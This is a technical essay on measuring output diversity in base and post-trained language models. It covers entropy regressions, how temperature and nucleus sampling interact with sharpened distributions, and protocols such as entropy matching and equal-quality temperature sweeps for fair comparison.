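To test whether entropy produces differences in meaning, Cheng and colleagues calculated the mean cosine distance between the embeddings of each prompt's outputs. This gave 2,400 values, one for each combination of prompt and model. They then fitted a regression for the expected distance $\mu$. In simplified form,

$$\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = \alpha + \beta_1 R + \beta_2 A + \beta_3 RA + f_A(1/N) + \text{task, prompt and model family}.$$

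Here $R$ is the entropy rate in standard deviations from its mean, and $A$ is 1 for a tuned model and 0 for a base model. The curve $f_A$ allows the effect of length to be nonlinear and to differ between base and tuned models.

The estimates were $\beta_1=0.688$, $\beta_2=-0.325$ and $\beta_3=1.323$. The slope of the entropy rate is therefore 0.688 for base models and $0.688+1.323=2.011$ for tuned models, almost three times as steep. Cheng and colleagues conclude that tuned models convert uncertainty about tokens into differences in meaning more efficiently.

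The negative $\beta_2$, however, means that at the same length and an average entropy rate, a tuned model's outputs are closer in meaning than a base model's. Because the tuned slope is steeper, the gap would close at an entropy rate about a quarter of a standard deviation above the mean. Every tuned model's average is below that point, according to the branching factors in the table. At the entropy rates typical of tuned models, the regression therefore mostly predicts less variety in meaning than for a base model with the same entropy rate, although the size of the gap also depends on length.

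The steeper slope could also arise without any gain in efficiency. The regression fits a straight line to the effect of the entropy rate within each group. If the true relationship is steep at low entropy and flattens at high entropy, tuned models would show a steeper slope because most of them have low entropy. The published checks vary the embeddings, the diversity score and the prompts, but they all use a linear fit.

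| Version of the regression | Base slope | Tuned slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.69 | 2.01 | 2.9 |
| Top 5,000 tokens instead of 100 | 0.56 | 2.06 | 3.7 |
| Five worked examples in each prompt | 0.12 | 0.60 | 5.2 |
| Different embedding model (E5-Mistral) | 0.30 | 1.36 | 4.6 |
| Vendi score instead of mean distance | 0.58 | 1.62 | 2.8 |
| Entropy of clusters with the same meaning | 0.66 | 1.10 | 1.7 |

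The tuned slope is steeper in every version, but the size of the difference varies. The ratio is smallest in the last row, where a language model judged which outputs were equivalent. That version measures differences in meaning most directly.

### Whether the higher totals survive other settings

Gemma's higher total on stories depends on two features of the experiment. The experiment kept only the top 100 tokens, which usually discards more of a base model's probability than an aligned model's. The base models also tended to stop early on story prompts, which further lowered their totals.

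Cheng and colleagues tested both by repeating the experiment with the top 5,000 tokens and, separately, with five worked examples in each prompt to show base models what an answer looks like. The table gives the changes after tuning on the story task.

| Setting | Gemma, branching factor | Gemma, total entropy | Qwen, branching factor | Qwen, total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 tokens | −75% | +29% | −48% | +2% |
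| Top 5,000 tokens | −82% | +4% | −61% | −25% |
| Five worked examples | −69% | −46% | −68% | −80% |

With the top 5,000 tokens, Gemma's increase is smaller than its standard error of 6.8 percentage points. With worked examples, total entropy fell in all twelve comparisons. The finding that tuning can increase total entropy on stories is therefore not robust, but branching factor drops in every setting.

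The worked examples introduce their own bias. Base models often went on to generate more questions and answers, and Llama's total entropy on mathematics rose from 458 to 2,413 nats. Short example answers also made tuned models write shorter stories. Total entropy therefore depends heavily on where an output ends.

The branching factor also depends on the length cutoff. Tuned Llama's branching factor on stories rose from 3.07 to 6.04 when the experimenters kept 5,000 tokens instead of 100. This may be because an occasional unlikely token changes the story's direction and makes the rest less predictable.

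### Many wordings of one story

Even a reliable increase in total entropy would not show that a model tells more stories. If $S$ is the story that a text tells, the chain rule also gives

$$H(Y) = H(S) + H(Y \mid S),$$

which is the entropy of the story plus the entropy of its wording. Suppose model B's first token chooses between two plots and every later token chooses between synonyms. Only 0.7 of its 28.4 nats then concern the plot. If model A's first token chooses among eight plots, its plot entropy is 2.1 nats, three times model B's, even though its total is lower.

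Gemma's totals of 692 and 892 nats correspond to about $10^{300}$ and $10^{387}$ equally likely responses, so a sample of 100 outputs from either model would almost never contain a word-for-word repeat, but all 100 could still have the same plot.

Incoherent text can also raise token entropy without adding ideas. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) measured the semantic entropy of sets of ten comments about news articles. This metric groups outputs by meaning and takes the entropy of the groups' shares. Raising the sampling temperature until the text turned into random characters lowered semantic entropy from 1.83 to 0.12, because the judging model usually classified nonsense comments as similar.

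Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence about stories in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They had base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 write stories that began "Once upon a time", supplying those words to the base models as the start of the output to keep them on task. A language model then labeled eight features of each story, including its genre, location and main character's name. The average entropy of these labels was substantially lower for the tuned models. Entropy rose with model size among base models but generally fell among tuned ones. Asking a tuned model for several different stories in one conversation narrowed the gap but did not close it.

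Cheng and colleagues tested different models, and off-topic text from base models may have added some variety to the labels. But the results are consistent with tuned models producing many wordings of fewer stories. G. and Lindsey found a similar pattern with simpler requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". They sampled 50 answers to each of eight prompts at a temperature of 1. On every prompt, the tuned model's answers covered fewer topics than the base model's, and its most common topic made up a larger share of them.

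## Why the same temperature treats base and aligned models differently

Most comparisons sample the base and aligned models at the same temperature. An aligned model usually has a sharper next-token distribution before temperature is applied, so the same setting changes its output by a different amount. A nucleus cutoff can widen the difference because it often leaves fewer options in a sharper distribution.

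### A base model and its sharpened copy

Dividing the logits by $T$ is equivalent to raising every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show. If $p_i$ is a token's probability at $T=1$, then

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Temperature changes the gaps between token probabilities without changing their order. Nucleus sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches the top-p threshold, then rescales their probabilities.

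Suppose a base model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and post-training squares these and rescales them to sum to 1. The aligned model's probabilities are then 0.533, 0.3, 0.133 and 0.033. The last two columns give the effective number of choices, which is the exponential of the entropy.

| Setting for both models | Base probabilities | Aligned probabilities | Base choices | Aligned choices |
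|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T=0.5$ | 0.533, 0.300, 0.133, 0.033 | 0.723, 0.229, 0.045, 0.003 | 2.94 | 2.07 |
| $T=1$ | 0.400, 0.300, 0.200, 0.100 | 0.533, 0.300, 0.133, 0.033 | 3.60 | 2.94 |
| $T=2$ | 0.325, 0.282, 0.230, 0.163 | 0.400, 0.300, 0.200, 0.100 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| $T=1$, top-p 0.8 | 0.444, 0.333, 0.222, 0 | 0.640, 0.360, 0, 0 | 2.89 | 1.92 |

At $T=2$, the aligned model reproduces the base model's $T=1$ distribution exactly, because taking square roots undoes the squaring. At any temperature, this aligned model behaves like the base model at half that temperature. Running both at $T=1$ is therefore the same as comparing the base model at $T=1$ and $T=0.5$.

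The size of the measured gap also depends on the shared setting. The base model has 42% more effective choices than the aligned model at $T=0.5$, 22% more at $T=1$ and 8% more at $T=2$. With top-p at 0.8, the gap is 50%, because the base model keeps three tokens and the aligned model keeps two. Raising top-p to 0.85 lets both keep three, and the gap drops to 10%.

The order in which the decoder applies temperature and the nucleus cutoff also matters. If temperature comes first, the aligned model at $T=2$ keeps the same three tokens as the base model at $T=1$. If the cutoff comes first, it removes the aligned model's third token, and raising the temperature afterward cannot restore it.

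Mattei and Loureiro also give a formula for how quickly entropy responds to temperature. In terms of $T$, it is

$$\frac{dH}{dT} = \frac{\text{Var}(z)}{T^3},$$

where $\text{Var}(z)$ is the variance of the logits under the distribution at that temperature. At $T=1$, the variance is 0.18 for the base model in the example and 0.41 for the aligned one, so a slight increase in temperature adds more than twice as much entropy to the aligned model. The opposite happens when an aligned model is almost certain of its choice. If one token's logit is 14 higher than that of the only alternative, the variance is about 0.0002, and small changes in temperature around 1 do almost nothing.

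### Where the sharpening comes from

In its standard form, reinforcement learning rewards good responses but penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model $\pi_0$, usually the SFT model. For a given prompt, it looks for the distribution $\pi$ over whole responses $y$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

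Here $R(y)$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $\pi$ is from the reference. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0,$$

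and solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\exp\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ rescales the total to 1. The optimum is thus the reference distribution with every response reweighted by $\exp(R/\beta)$. With $\beta=0.1$, a response whose reward is 0.2 higher than another's gains a factor of $e^2\approx7.4$ over it. Halving $\beta$ squares that factor.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the form of this solution to work on control theory from 2005 and 2007, before it was used in language models. DPO aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. SFT has no such reward, but it can also narrow a distribution if its example answers are similar.

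### What temperature can undo

Whether temperature can reverse this reweighting depends on what the reward favors. Suppose the reward rises with how likely a response already was, perhaps because raters prefer familiar text, so that $R(y) = c\log\pi_0(y)$. Then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1+c/\beta}.$$

If each response is a single token, a temperature of $1+c/\beta$ undoes this uniform sharpening. The worked example is the case where $c=\beta$.

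Now suppose the reward instead multiplies the third answer's weight by 10. The base model's probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.143, 0.107, 0.714 and 0.036. No temperature restores the original distribution, because the third answer stays the most likely at every setting. At a temperature of about 2.4, the effective number returns to the base model's 3.6, but the third answer has a probability of 44%, compared with 20% in the base model. Two models can therefore have equal diversity scores but different most likely answers.

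An experimenter with access to both models' token probabilities can tell these cases apart by plotting the aligned model's log-probabilities against the base model's for the next token after the same text. Uniform sharpening gives a straight line, and sampling the aligned model at a temperature equal to the line's slope undoes the sharpening. Points far from the line are tokens whose probabilities post-training raised or lowered individually.

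A reward of 1 for every valid answer and 0 for the rest should do less damage to variety. It multiplies the probability of every valid answer by the same factor, so their proportions don't change. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why training may still collapse onto a few of them. A real network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, and training then has to trade validity against closeness to the reference model.

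For example, suppose half of the reference model's answers are valid. One available policy keeps the variety of those valid answers and is valid 95% of the time, with a KL divergence of 0.49 from the reference model. Another always gives the same valid answer, which had a probability of 0.001 under the reference model, so its divergence is 6.9. The second policy scores higher once $\beta$ is below about 0.008, because its extra KL penalty is then smaller than the reward it gains by avoiding the 5% of invalid answers.

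Early research on calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and how often it is right, found signs of both changes that temperature can correct and changes that it can't. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an RLHF model looked badly overconfident, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on several tasks. The paper warned that heavier training might cause distortions that temperature can't fix. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) then found that GPT-4's token probabilities were less well calibrated than the confidence levels it stated in words, even after temperature scaling. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a preference for confident wording persisted at maximum temperature. Preference training may not have caused all of this, since *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that RLHF did little further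 harm to the calibration of instruction-tuned models.

Newer models can put so much probability on one option that raising the temperature doesn't help. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts for which every option should be equally likely. The models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls, and on some prompts the logit gap exceeded 14. With two options and a gap of 14, the second has a probability of less than 0.1% at $T=2$, and raising it to 10% would take a temperature of about 6.4. At that temperature, unrelated tokens would probably receive most of the probability.

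A model may still produce the missing options when asked differently. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), repeatedly asking Llama 3.3 70B to name one destination for flights from Indianapolis produced a degenerate distribution at both $T=0.2$ and $T=1$. When asked instead to list destinations with probabilities, the model gave 34 or 35, with an effective number of about 16 to 19. Its narrow answers at $T=1$ therefore don't show that it had lost the alternatives.

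### One token at a time

The optimum above concerns whole responses, but a decoder applies temperature to each token separately. Meng, Xie and Chen (2026), in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, give a short proof that the two operations differ. Let $\alpha = 1/T$. Sampling at temperature $T$ rescales the probabilities at every step by

$$Z_t(y_{<t}) = \sum_v p(v \mid y_{<t})^{\alpha},$$

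where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The probability of a whole response is then

$$\prod_t \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})^{\alpha}}{Z_t(y_{<t})} = \frac{p(y)^{\alpha}}{\prod_t Z_t(y_{<t})}.$$

Sharpening the distribution over whole responses gives $p(y)^{\alpha}/Z$, with the same constant $Z$ for every response. Sharpening each token's distribution gives the same result only if the product of the normalizers $Z_t$ is the same for every response. It usually isn't, because each $Z_t$ depends on the text written so far.

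For example, suppose the same four probabilities belong to two-word answers. The first answer begins with "A" and the other three begin with "The", so the first word is "A" with probability 0.4 and "The" with probability 0.6.

| Answer | Base model | Squared as whole answers | Base model at $T=0.5$ | Squared model at $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" answer | 0.400 | 0.533 | 0.308 | 0.517 |
| First "The" answer | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.445 | 0.242 |
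| Second "The" answer | 0.200 | 0.133 | 0.198 | 0.161 |
| Third "The" answer | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.049 | 0.081 |

Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes the base model's most likely answer less likely. The decoder first sharpens the choice between "A" and "The", which makes "The" more likely because three answers begin with it. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses a similar example to show that low temperatures favor tokens with many moderately likely continuations, while sharpening whole responses favors tokens with one very likely continuation.

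The last column matters most for comparing base and aligned models. A temperature of 2 doesn't recover the base distribution, even though post-training sharpened the answers uniformly. The "A" answer has a probability of 0.517 instead of 0.4. Exact recovery would require rescaling over all possible responses, which is impractical for long text. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) calls the usual token-by-token method "myopic" and fine-tunes a model to approximate exact rescaling.

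Raising the temperature can lower the total entropy of a text. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token model whose first token is almost a coin flip. If the slightly more likely token comes first, the second token is another near coin flip; otherwise, the second token is nearly certain. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the nearly certain branch more common, so total entropy falls from 1.077 to 1.053 nats. The effect is tiny and the model is artificial, but the example shows that a higher temperature, which increases the variety of single tokens, does not necessarily increase the variety of whole texts.

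Post-training may also sharpen the next-token distribution much more at some steps than at others. Yang and colleagues found the widest gaps in branching factor between base and aligned models at the start of an output. A single temperature would have to correct a tenfold difference there without making later tokens incoherent. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses uneven changes in calibration after RLHF by predicting a separate temperature for each token.

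Reinforcement learning seems to do more than sharpen a base model's distribution over whole responses. Karan and Du approximated the sharpened distribution, in which each response's probability is raised to a power, by repeatedly regenerating parts of an answer and accepting or rejecting each change. The sampled answers were nearly as accurate as those of a model trained with reinforcement learning on math problems. But when each method had many attempts per problem, sharpened sampling solved more problems than the trained model. This suggests that training causes an extra loss of variety, though a larger exponent might have narrowed the sampled answers just as much.

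### Entropy calibration in base and tuned models

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares the entropy of a model's own text with its log loss on human text. Log loss is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens people wrote, where $p$ is the probability the model gives each token, so it rises when the model gives low probability to some of what people write. A model is calibrated in this sense if its entropy equals its log loss. Too much entropy tends to produce incoherent text, and too little produces repetition.

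Cao and colleagues gave base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a program and had them write up to 1,024 more. At $T=1$, the models had too much entropy, and the excess grew as the text got longer. Cao and colleagues suggest that an occasional rare token makes the rest of the text less predictable. Yang and colleagues, however, found that entropy per token fell with length, probably because their nucleus cutoff of 0.9 removed most of those rare tokens.

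For every family except Pythia, Cao and colleagues then tried temperatures of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 and also tested the instruction-tuned versions at $T=1$. Lower temperatures reduced entropy and raised log loss, and the temperature at which entropy matched log loss was similar for base models of different sizes. Instruction tuning generally had the same effects, but in Qwen2.5 they were stronger in larger models, and the largest tuned models had too little entropy.

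A shared temperature of 0.8 would therefore remove some of a large base model's excess randomness but push its tuned version further below the entropy of human text. A shared temperature of 1 avoids the second problem, but the base model's measured diversity then includes variety that comes from derailed text.

The pattern didn't hold in the Llama 3 family, where instruction tuning seemed to increase the calibration error. Cao and colleagues suspect a tokenizer problem caused this. The models were also continuing human text, which differs from ordinary use. G. and Lindsey's measurements suggest that aligned models are much more certain when they write chat answers, so the gap could be larger in chat.

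### Alignment methods at two temperatures

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) further trained an SFT version of the first LLaMA 7B with PPO, DPO, KTO (which learns from answers labeled good or bad) and ORPO. They sampled 16 responses per prompt at temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0. Their diversity score averaged an embedding distance, a score based on whether one response implies another, and EAD.

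At $T=1$, the combined score was similar for all methods, but every method except ORPO had a lower embedding distance than the SFT model. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 increased diversity for every method, and the paper concludes that tuning temperature can largely offset the effect of alignment on diversity.

The experiment doesn't establish this, because raising the temperature increased diversity in the SFT model as well. A test would have to run the aligned models at a higher temperature than the SFT model and check whether the gap closes without loss of quality. Janiak and colleagues didn't try temperatures above 1, which an aligned model would be most likely to need. Their baseline was already fine-tuned, so the results don't measure any diversity that SFT removed from the pretrained model.

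The study does show that temperature can reverse the outcome of a comparison. It compared output diversity on two tasks, following ordinary instructions and summarizing Reddit posts. For all five models, the task that appeared to produce more varied output at $T=0.1$ appeared to produce less varied output at $T=1$.

The side effects of a higher temperature also differed. Conciseness fell by 6.1 percentage points for KTO, and by 9.8 points when a reward model picked the best of 16 SFT responses. Factual accuracy did not decline. Janiak and colleagues suggest this is because aligned models are so confident that temperature has little effect on their answers, which fits the case above of a nearly certain model.

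### Temperature compared with changes to the prompt

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) tests whether a model can stand in for a population of people with different ideas. It compares five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each pair made up of a version with preference training and a version without it. In one task, 150 simulated people each named the color they associated with each of 199 words, twice per word. The score compares how much one person's two answers differ to how much answers differ between people. Real people scored 15.82, and no model scored close to that.

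To create variety, the researchers either raised the temperature from its default (between 0.7 and 1.0) to 1.5 and 2.0, or put a description of a person, an unrelated sentence or a scrambled sentence before the question. The regression coefficient was 0.294 for prompt changes and 0.093 for temperature, while preference training lowered the score by 0.495. Aligned models scored about the same as their counterparts or lower, except for the Gemma pair in the temperature tests.

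The small coefficient for temperature partly follows from the design. When only the temperature changes, all 150 simulated people draw their answers from the same distribution, so one person's two answers differ as much, on average, as answers from two different people. Temperature can raise the score only through random noise. Giving each person a different prompt produces different distributions, which the score is meant to detect. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether temperature increases the variety of answers to a single repeated prompt.

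In a second task, models simulating different people judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. The score was the estimated probability that the simulated people had more than one concept of the same thing. Higher temperatures lowered this probability slightly, with a coefficient of −0.018, compared with 0.019 for prompt changes and −0.079 for preference training. The simulated people often disagreed, but they rarely split into consistent groups, as they would if some shared one concept and others shared another.

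These results also can't show how a pretrained model responds to temperature. The only one in the study, Llama 2, gave so many invalid answers that Murthy and colleagues left it out of both tasks, and they excluded some of the other models' high-temperature results for the same reason. The remaining results mostly compare instruction-tuned models with and without preference training.

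## Choosing the temperature for each model

No single temperature allows a neutral comparison between a base model and its aligned version, because the same setting changes a sharper distribution by a different amount than a flatter one. The right choice depends on what the experimenter wants to know.

| Protocol | Temperature for each model | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Identical settings | The same for both | What changes if a user replaces one model with the other and leaves the sampler alone? |
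| Recommended settings | Each developer's own recommendation | How varied is each model's output in ordinary use? |
| No truncation | 1 for both, with every cutoff turned off | How varied is the distribution that each model learned? |
| Matched entropy | Whatever makes the average next-token entropies equal | Do the models differ in anything besides overall sharpness? |
| Equal quality | A range of temperatures for each | Which model gives more variety at the same level of quality? |

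### Identical and recommended settings

To compare models at identical settings, the experimenter uses the same temperature, nucleus threshold and length limit for both, draws K outputs per prompt from each and compares their diversity scores. This suits a developer who plans to put a new model into an existing product without changing anything else. The result holds only for the settings tested. For example, when one model is just a sharpened copy of the other, the gap between their scores shrinks as the shared temperature rises. Repeating the comparison at a second temperature shows whether the size of the gap, or even the ranking, changes.

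The experimenter can run each model at the settings its documentation recommends and at its natural output length. The resulting gap in diversity describes what users get, but readers can easily mistake it for an effect of training. It may also reflect the settings, which developers often choose with accuracy in mind. Some base models have no recommended settings. If both models do, the experimenter can also run each one at the other's settings and compare the four scores to see how much of the gap depends on the settings.

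### A temperature of 1 without truncation

To sample from the distribution a model learned, the experimenter must set temperature and top-p to 1 and turn off top-k sampling, repetition penalties and min-p, a cutoff that drops tokens far less likely than the most likely one. The sampling software may load a model's default settings automatically, so its settings are worth checking too.

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) tested 12 post-trained models at a temperature and top-p of 1. One test had 102 requests for a random item, such as a name, a city or an animal. For each request, they counted how many different first tokens it took to cover 90% of the probability. The average was only 2.3 tokens for Gemma 3 27B and 3.5 for Qwen3 14B, so these models' answers are narrow even before any cutoff.

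For base models, this protocol can mislead in the other direction, because derailed text adds to the measured variety. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a temperature of 1 to draw ten replies to each of a set of open-ended chat requests from Llama 3 8B and its aligned version. The base model gave 8.13 distinct answers on average and the aligned model 2.58. But a reward model rated the base model's replies at 1.28 and the aligned model's at 7.62, so many of the base model's distinct answers were probably useless.

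### Matching entropies

Entropy matching adjusts one model's temperature until its next-token distributions are, on average, as spread out as the other model's. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose held-out text and run both models over it without generating anything, recording the logits at each of its $M$ response positions.
2. Compute model B's mean entropy at a temperature of 1.
3. Find the temperature $T^*$ at which model A has the same mean entropy.
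4. Draw new outputs from model A at $T^*$ and from model B at 1, and compare their diversity.

In symbols, with $z_m$ for model A's logits at position $m$,

$$\bar H_A(T) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(\text{softmax}(z_m/T)\big), \qquad \bar H_A(T^*) = \bar H_B(1).$$

On fixed text, the logits don't depend on the temperature, and the entropy at each position rises with the temperature. A simple search therefore finds $T^*$ without running the model again.

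Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this method as a control in *Beyond Distribution Matching*, a study of supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3 4B Base with several methods that try to preserve what the model learned in pretraining. An existing method, LP-SFT, keeps the probabilities of plausible alternative tokens close to their original values. Their own method, SRP-SFT, only stops the gaps between those alternatives from shrinking. SRP-SFT scored higher on math and code, but its distribution was also sharper, with a mean entropy of 0.802 nats compared with 0.938 for LP-SFT. Sharper sampling can raise accuracy by itself, so the higher scores might have come entirely from the sharpness and not from what the model preserved.

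To check this, they measured entropy at 280,908 token positions in the responses of 998 held-out examples. Multiplying the LP-SFT model's logits by 1.0993, equivalent to a temperature of 0.91, made the two entropies equal. They then sampled from the rescaled model at their usual temperatures of 0.6 for math and 0.8 for code.

| Test | LP-SFT | LP-SFT, entropy matched | SRP-SFT | Share of the gap closed |
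|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, correct on the first try | 49.56% | 51.96% | 54.56% | 48% |
| Code, mean of four scores | 65.91% | 67.53% | 69.50% | 45% |

About half of the advantage therefore remained after matching. This study measured accuracy, but the same control works for a diversity score. The entropies matched at a temperature of 1 on text from a dataset, but the tests used lower temperatures and the models' own answers, so the entropies may not have been equal during the tests.

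The choice of text matters even more when comparing a base model with an aligned one. G. and Lindsey found that an aligned model's entropy can be far lower on its own chat answers than on web text, so matching entropies on web text would leave its chat answers much less varied than the base model's. Matching on each model's own outputs avoids this, but those outputs change with the temperature, so the experimenter has to generate new ones at every step of the search. A study that matches entropies should state which text it used.

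Two models with the same average entropy can also distribute it very differently across positions. Suppose one model has 0.5 nats of entropy at each of ten positions, and another has 5 nats at the first position and none at the other nine. Both average 0.5 nats. The first model makes a small choice at every position, while the second chooses among about 148 equally likely openings and then always finishes each one the same way. Their outputs could differ greatly in meaning.

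Entropy matching also removes differences in overall sharpness, which may be what made the aligned model's answers repetitive. Even if the gap disappears after matching, users of the aligned model at its normal temperature will still get less variety.

#### Matching the variety of training text

Wu and Farnia matched a different kind of entropy, their embedding-based measure of how much continuations vary beyond what their opening words explain. OLMo without post-training reached the training text's value at a temperature of about 1.9.

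They then checked the continuations with two scores. The first is precision, the share of generated continuations that fall in the region occupied by the training continuations, so the training text scores 1 by definition. The second is the negative log-likelihood under an independent language model, which is higher when the text is less predictable. They also tested drawing ten continuations per opening and giving more weight to the underrepresented ones, as an alternative to raising the temperature.

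| Continuations | Precision | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 1.000 | 4.679 |
| OLMo at a temperature of about 1.9 | 0.930 | 4.938 |
| OLMo with reweighted samples | 0.979 | 3.713 |

At a temperature of 1.9, the model had the same measured variety as its training text, but 7% of its continuations fell outside the region that text covers, and they were less likely under the independent model. Wu and Farnia give no figures for a temperature of 1, so it is unclear how much of this loss in precision came from raising the temperature.

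The reweighted samples scored better on both measures. For the opening "A vibrant city in Northern America is", reweighting lowered Toronto's share from 20.6% to 17.7% and raised Miami's from 1.8% to 4.6%. Wu and Farnia treat a lower negative log-likelihood as better. But if the goal is to resemble the training text, the high-temperature samples are closer. Their negative log-likelihood differs from that of the training text by only 0.26, compared with 0.97 for the reweighted samples. Reweighting seems to have produced text that is more predictable than real text.

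### Comparing diversity at equal quality

A sweep replaces the single score for each model with a curve:

1. Choose a measure of quality that is fair to both models.
2. Sample from each model at six or more temperatures, with the same prompts and the same K. The base model usually needs lower temperatures than the aligned one.
3. At each temperature, average quality and diversity over the prompts and plot one against the other.
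4. Pick a quality level that both curves reach, and read each model's diversity at that level.

The Llama 3 results show why measuring each model at one temperature isn't enough to compare them. At a temperature of 1, the base model is more diverse and the aligned model is better, and there is no standard for how much diversity is worth a given gain in quality. Dividing the factor of 5.95 by 3.15 would not provide one, because a reward model's scale has no natural zero. The table below shows two cases, each of which adds invented results at other temperatures to the two real points. The base model's curve is the same in both cases, but the aligned model responds to temperature differently.

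| Model and temperature | Quality | Distinct answers, case A | Distinct answers, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 1.0 (real) | 1.28 | 8.13 | 8.13 |
| Base, 0.6 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Base, 0.3 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Aligned, 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| Aligned, 1.5 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Aligned, 1.0 (real) | 7.62 | 2.58 | 2.58 |

At a quality of 5, a straight line between neighboring points gives the base model 4.2 distinct answers in both cases. The aligned model has 5.0 in case A and 3.1 in case B. The two real points therefore do not show which model is more diverse at equal quality.

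Sometimes the curves share no quality level at which to compare the models' diversity. For example, if the base model never scores above 4 and the aligned model never scores below 6 without producing nonsense, extending the curves until they overlap would be guesswork.

#### What the curves looked like

Wang, Yang and colleagues drew such curves for 11 diversity scores and two quality scores on chat requests, NoveltyBench and story writing. They rescaled each plot so that quality runs from the base model's value at a temperature of 1 to the aligned model's, and diversity runs from the aligned model's value to the maximum possible. The area under a curve within this square, which they call coverage, is large if a model's outputs can be both good and varied.

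On meaning-based scores, average coverage was only 0.098 for the base model and 0.104 for the aligned model. Changing the temperature therefore gave neither model many good combinations of quality and variety. The aligned model lost quality before it gained much variety, and the base model lost variety before it gained much quality. The similar coverage areas don't show that the models are equally diverse at any particular quality level, because curves with the same area can lie in different parts of the square.

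On word-based scores, the aligned model's coverage was much higher, at 0.269 compared with 0.098. Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute these strong results to high temperatures, which make the model write long, low-quality text that looks diverse. An experimenter who plots only Distinct-n or self-BLEU could therefore greatly overestimate how much variety temperature restores.

Their proposed solution, base-aligned model collaboration, uses both models to write each output. In the best version, the aligned model writes punctuation and formatting. For other words, the base model takes over wherever its most likely token has a probability below a threshold, since many continuations are plausible there. Raising the threshold lets the base model write more of the words, so the threshold controls the balance between diversity and quality, as temperature does for a single model. The method's average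 coverage on meaning-based scores was 0.360, more than three times that of either model alone. The pair can therefore produce a good deal of usable variety that changing one model's temperature doesn't.

One of their tests compared methods at equal quality. They set the threshold so that the combined output of a Llama 3.1 70B pair had the same average reward, 8.08, as the aligned model with min-p sampling. At that level, 15% of the combined outputs had a similarity below 0.6, compared with 8% for min-p.

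#### The choice of quality measure

A comparison at equal quality is reliable only if the measure of quality is. The collaboration study used two measures. One was perplexity under the aligned model, or how predictable the text is to that model, which favors text that the aligned model would write itself. The other was a reward model, which can also miss what people notice. On one automatic comparison, the aligned model scored 5.93 and the combined method 5.85, so they looked equal, but four expert annotators gave the aligned model's NoveltyBench answers an average of 2.83 out of 5 and the combined method's 4.04. Checking a sample of outputs from each curve by hand would reveal this kind of disagreement between automatic scores and human ratings.

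### How far a higher temperature can go

Sampling at a very high temperature must eventually fail, and *Improving Diversity in Language Models* proves a limit. Let $V$ be the size of the vocabulary, $L$ the length of the text in tokens and $Z$ the largest difference between any two logits. At temperature $T$, even the least likely token has at least $e^{-Z/T}$ times the probability of the most likely one. No token can then have a probability above $e^{Z/T}/V$, and no text of $L$ tokens can have one above $e^{ZL/T}/V^L$. Adding this up over the set $S$ of acceptable texts gives

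$$\Pr(\text{acceptable text}) \le \frac{|S|}{V^L}\,e^{ZL/T}.$$

As $T$ grows, the exponential approaches 1, so the limit approaches the tiny share of all possible token sequences that are acceptable. The paper estimated how many tokens are plausible at a typical step by counting those that make up 90% of a strong model's probability. These were about 4% of the vocabulary for stories and 0.03% for programming problems. At 4% per step, a random sequence of ten tokens has a probability of about $10^{-14}$ of being acceptable.

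The bound can't predict where the decline begins in practice. With 4% of tokens acceptable and a logit range of 20, it drops below 1 only at temperatures above about 6, and real models fail at much lower temperatures.

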